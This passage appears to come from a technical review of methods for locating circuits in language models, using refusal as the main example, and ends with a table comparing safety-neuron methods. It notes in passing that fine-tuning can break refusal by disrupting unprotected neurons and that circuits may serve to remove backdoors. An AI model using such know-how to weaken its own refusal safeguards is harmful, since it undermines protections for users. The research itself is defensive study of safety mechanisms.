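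How researchers calculate overlap can also decide whether a method passes. With the widest cut-off that Li and colleagues tried, Wanda's ten sets of weights for Llama-2-7B-Chat had an overlap of 0.72 across all ten. Because the sets are equal in size, the average overlap between pairs must be at least about 0.83. The result falls short of Li and colleagues' ideal, but the pairwise average would pass the threshold of 0.8, although comparing ten different datasets is a different test from comparing 100 resamples of one.

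Passing a bootstrap resampling test shows that a circuit does not depend on a few particular requests in the dataset. It cannot show whether the circuit also holds for kinds of requests that the dataset lacks. If a researcher collects 200 requests about drugs, no resample will contain one about fraud.

Méloux and colleagues also advise repeating the search on the same data with different settings, and disclosing when a mechanism appears under only one combination of settings. They recommend varying the counterfactual input too, for example by adding different amounts of noise. They give no threshold for either test.

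To study refusal, a researcher could find a circuit using replacement values from a harmless request with nearly the same wording, then find another using values from an unrelated request. Components that appear in both circuits depend less on the choice of counterfactual, though both comparisons could still miss the same backup component.

### Prompts and models outside the search

To test a refusal circuit on an unseen type of harm, a researcher could search for the circuit using requests about every harm except weapons, then run it on requests about weapons. The researcher should compare it with a circuit found on weapons requests alone, making the same allowance for noise that Rai and colleagues made when they compared variants of a task.

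A circuit should be tested on prompts that differ substantially from those used to find it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Rai and colleagues found a circuit for recalling the first object in a list. Its score fell gradually from 0.93 on that task to 0.27 when the prompt asked for the eighth object. Testing only the second object would have given a misleadingly good result. Passing a test therefore supports the claim only for the kinds of prompt tested.

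A claim that the procedure works on other models needs a different test. The researcher should choose the settings on one model, repeat the search on another without changing them, and measure reliability and locality again. If she adjusts the settings until the second search succeeds, she has shown only that some settings work on that model.

### Controls and known answers

Random controls show whether the choice of components matters. The researcher applies the same intervention to many random sets with the same number of components in each layer as the circuit, and counts how many have a smaller effect than the circuit does. Passing this test shows only that the method does better than chance, as with Shi and colleagues' random circuits.

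Testing a method on models with built-in circuits shows directly which edges it misses and which it includes unnecessarily. It can also expose failures of the method that might otherwise look like a property of the model. For example, EAP usually missed the circuit built into one InterpBench model. Geng and colleagues found that EAP's circuits matched the model's answers only 26% of the time on average, while those from EAP-IG matched them every time.

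Circuits that researchers found by hand are a weaker standard, because a method that reproduces one exactly also reproduces any faults it has. The published circuit for completing Python documentation gave the full model's answer on only 34% of Geng and colleagues' test cases, and three of the four search methods found circuits of the same size that did slightly better on average.

No one knows the circuit for refusal in a large model, but researchers could build a small model with two separate routes to refusal and check whether a method finds one or both. Missing either route would be a clear reason to doubt the method, though finding both would not guarantee that it works on a model that learned refusal through ordinary training.

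A method should also test whether the model uses several mechanisms across its dataset. Rai and colleagues' grouping procedure can do this, with random groups as the control. In each of the seven pairs of task variants whose circuits had not transferred in either direction, at least 87% of prompts fell into a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment.

A dataset passes if its groups produce circuits no more specialised than those from random groups. Passing does not prove there is only one mechanism, because the procedure can miss smaller differences.

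### The same components or the same effect?

Li and colleagues expect a reliable method to return the same components each time. Geng and colleagues judge circuits by their behaviour and explicitly allow that different circuits can do the same job. Eswar and colleagues' results also support judging circuits by behaviour, since two sets of rows with almost no overlap both increased refusal.

A toy example shows why requiring the same components can be too strict. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six nodes. Its output is the XOR of all six nodes, which always equals $x_2$. One node holds $x_2$ itself. Two others hold $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ means XOR, and combining them also gives $x_2$:

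$$x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$$

The single node and the pair are both correct circuits, and they share no nodes. Either one alone reproduces the network's output for every input, and removing either one from the full network leaves the output stuck at 0. If a method returned the single node on one run and the pair on the next, the overlap between the runs would be 0, even though both circuits were correct.

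For a developer who wants to freeze weights, it isn't enough that a method's searches find circuits with the same effect. In the earlier example, refusal depends on 100 neurons and fails whenever 30 of them stop working, and two searches each return 50 neurons, with 20 in common. Disabling either set breaks refusal, but freezing the first set leaves the other 50 important neurons free to change, and fine-tuning can break refusal by disrupting only 30 of them.

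Freezing every neuron on either list would protect 80 neurons and leave 20 exposed, which is too few to break refusal in this example. Freezing only the 20 neurons that both searches found would leave 80 exposed. The developer therefore needs the union of the lists, while someone looking for the most stable part of a circuit would keep the intersection.

High overlap would not solve the developer's problem either. If every search returned the same 50 neurons, later training could still change the other 50. Low overlap is at least a sign that each list may be incomplete, and she can check this by ablating only the neurons in the second list that are missing from the first. If the model stops refusing, freezing the first list cannot be enough. Even if it keeps refusing, later training could still create a way around the frozen weights.

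The test should therefore match the claim. A paper that names particular heads as the location of refusal needs to show structural stability or report the alternatives. A circuit used to remove a backdoor only needs to have the same effect on new prompts and altered triggers. Freezing a safety region requires evidence that the region is complete, which neither structural stability nor a consistent effect provides alone.

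### Consensus across pruning settings

Some recent methods build stability into the search. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, starts with a graph for one prompt. Its nodes are features, which are patterns that a separately trained network extracts from the model's activations, and its edges are their direct effects on one another. Parekh prunes this graph with several combinations of thresholds and gives each edge a score:

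$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of pruned graphs that contain } e}{\text{total number of pruned graphs}}$$

Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. Those with a score of at least 0.5 count as possible alternatives, and the rest count as noise.

If every looser combination of thresholds keeps all the edges of the stricter ones, the consensus is just the strictest circuit. Parekh therefore pairs a strict threshold for nodes with a loose one for edges, and the reverse. With nine combinations, the average overlap between pruned graphs was 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B, so the graphs differed substantially.

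The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs, but retained 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. Parekh also replaced the activations of the circuit's nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. Across 20 prompts, the average shift was 19.4 for the circuit's nodes, 6.8 for random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes in the union.

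This is good evidence that the consensus contains important nodes, but weaker evidence that voting helps choose them. Edges with large weights survive almost any threshold, so a high stability score may mostly reflect a high original ranking. In a smaller analysis, the correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

Voting added 0.19 seconds, or 5.5%, to the time needed to build the graph. It is fast because it reuses one set of scores, but for the same reason it cannot correct errors in them. Each graph covers one prompt, so the method does not test stability across datasets. Parekh used short factual prompts and notes that the results may not extend to larger models or more complex behaviour.

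### Guarantees against changes to the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, vary the data instead. Their method can be added to an existing search:

1. Delete each prompt with a fixed probability $p_{\text{del}}$, and run the search on those that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge appears.
3. Include an edge if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, after allowing for sampling error. Exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise make no decision.

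The method then guarantees a degree of stability against any combination of up to $r$ added, deleted or replaced prompts:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.95$, $r$ is 9. If someone replaces nine prompts, the chance that step 1 deletes all nine is $0.95^9$, or about 63%, and in those cases the replacements make no difference. In the other 37%, the search could give a different answer. An edge that appeared in more than 90% of the original runs must still appear in more than 53% of the new ones.

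Anani and colleagues prove only that the edge keeps majority support on the edited data, although they state that the certified decision will not change. A share of 53% is a majority but is below the 90% needed for inclusion, so a new certified search on the edited data could leave the edge out.

The largest guarantees, which cover up to 59 changes, use a deletion rate of 99%. With 100 prompts, each random draw then keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of draws would be empty, so the result depends heavily on how the method handles empty draws. Edges that matter for only a third of the prompts would also tend to drop out. In a refusal dataset, these could include every edge that matters only for prompts about weapons.

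In GPT-2 small, certification reduced the share of the model's edges needed for perfect accuracy from 30% to 12.9% on IOI and from 4% to 1% on Greater-Than. On a harder version of IOI with distracting clauses, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. These are the best results from nine combinations of settings for each task, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

The image results illustrate how a circuit can perform well without describing the model. On a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full model scored 7%. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always gave that class as its answer would have scored 100%. Similarly, a refusal circuit that always refused would score 100% if it were tested only on harmful requests.

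Certification took 2.4 seconds on an image model, compared with 1 second for a single search. It was this fast because the scores for each image can be saved and averaged again for every run. Without that shortcut, it would have taken about 17 minutes. ACDC and learned masks cannot use the shortcut, because each decision depends on the whole dataset. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed roughly 10 GPU hours per circuit for ACDC, so even 100 runs would take about 1,000 GPU hours.

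### Proofs about the circuit's output

Hadad and colleagues prove that a finished circuit's output stays close to the full model's across a continuous range of inputs. They give the model and a copy of the circuit the same input and use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output. The search removes a component only if the verifier can still prove that the two outputs differ by less than a set amount across that range. A similar proof covers a range of replacement values for the removed components.

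The tests used small image networks. When the search checked only sample inputs, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits stayed within the limit for every small change to the images, depending on the dataset. All the circuits from the proof-based search stayed within the limit, and they were at most about a quarter larger on average. The proof-based search took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit on average, compared with less than a second for the search that checked only samples. Proofs about replacement values took up to 90 minutes.

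These proofs are not yet practical for large language models, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are too limited for the most advanced networks. Text would also need a different definition of a small change, because a proof that covers slight changes to the numbers representing a sentence would not cover rewording a harmful request.

None of the three papers tests refusal. Researchers could try the first two approaches on existing safety methods, but they should keep the components left out of the consensus, because these may include the backups that a developer needs to protect.

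### How the safety methods compare

The table applies these tests to methods that select components. "Mixed" means the result differed between models, interventions or measures, and "not tested" means none of the studies discussed so far reports a result. "Same components" includes comparisons across datasets, types of harm and types of attack. "Controls" includes random components, low-ranked components and base models.

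Four tests have no column because no method has a result for them. These are stability over 100 bootstrap resamples, variation of the counterfactual, recovery of a known circuit and a check for several mechanisms.

| Method | Reliability | Locality | Same components | Same effect on new data | Stable across settings | Controls | Works on other models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
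| SNIP and Wanda | Mixed | Mixed | Failed | Passed | Not tested | Mixed | Passed | Wei and colleagues; same components from Li and colleagues |
| SafeNeuron (Zhao and colleagues) | Passed | Passed | Failed | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Zhao and colleagues, as described by Li and colleagues; same components from Li and colleagues |
| Change score | Passed | Mixed | Not tested | Passed | Not tested | Passed | Passed | Chen and colleagues |
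| Ships and Sahara | Passed | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Failed | Not tested | Mixed | Zhou and colleagues |
| Safety layers | Passed | Passed | Mixed | Not tested | Not tested | Passed | Passed | Shen Li and colleagues; locality and same components from Li and colleagues |
| NLSR | Passed | Passed | Failed | Not tested | Mixed | Not tested | Not tested | Yi and colleagues; same components from Li and colleagues |
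| ASGuard | Passed | Failed | Failed | Mixed | Not tested | Mixed | Passed | Park and colleagues |
| LRP and IG rankings | Passed | Failed | Failed | Mixed | Failed | Passed | Passed | Eswar and colleagues |
| SafeSeek | Passed | Mixed | Not tested | Passed | Not tested | Not tested | Passed | Yu and colleagues |
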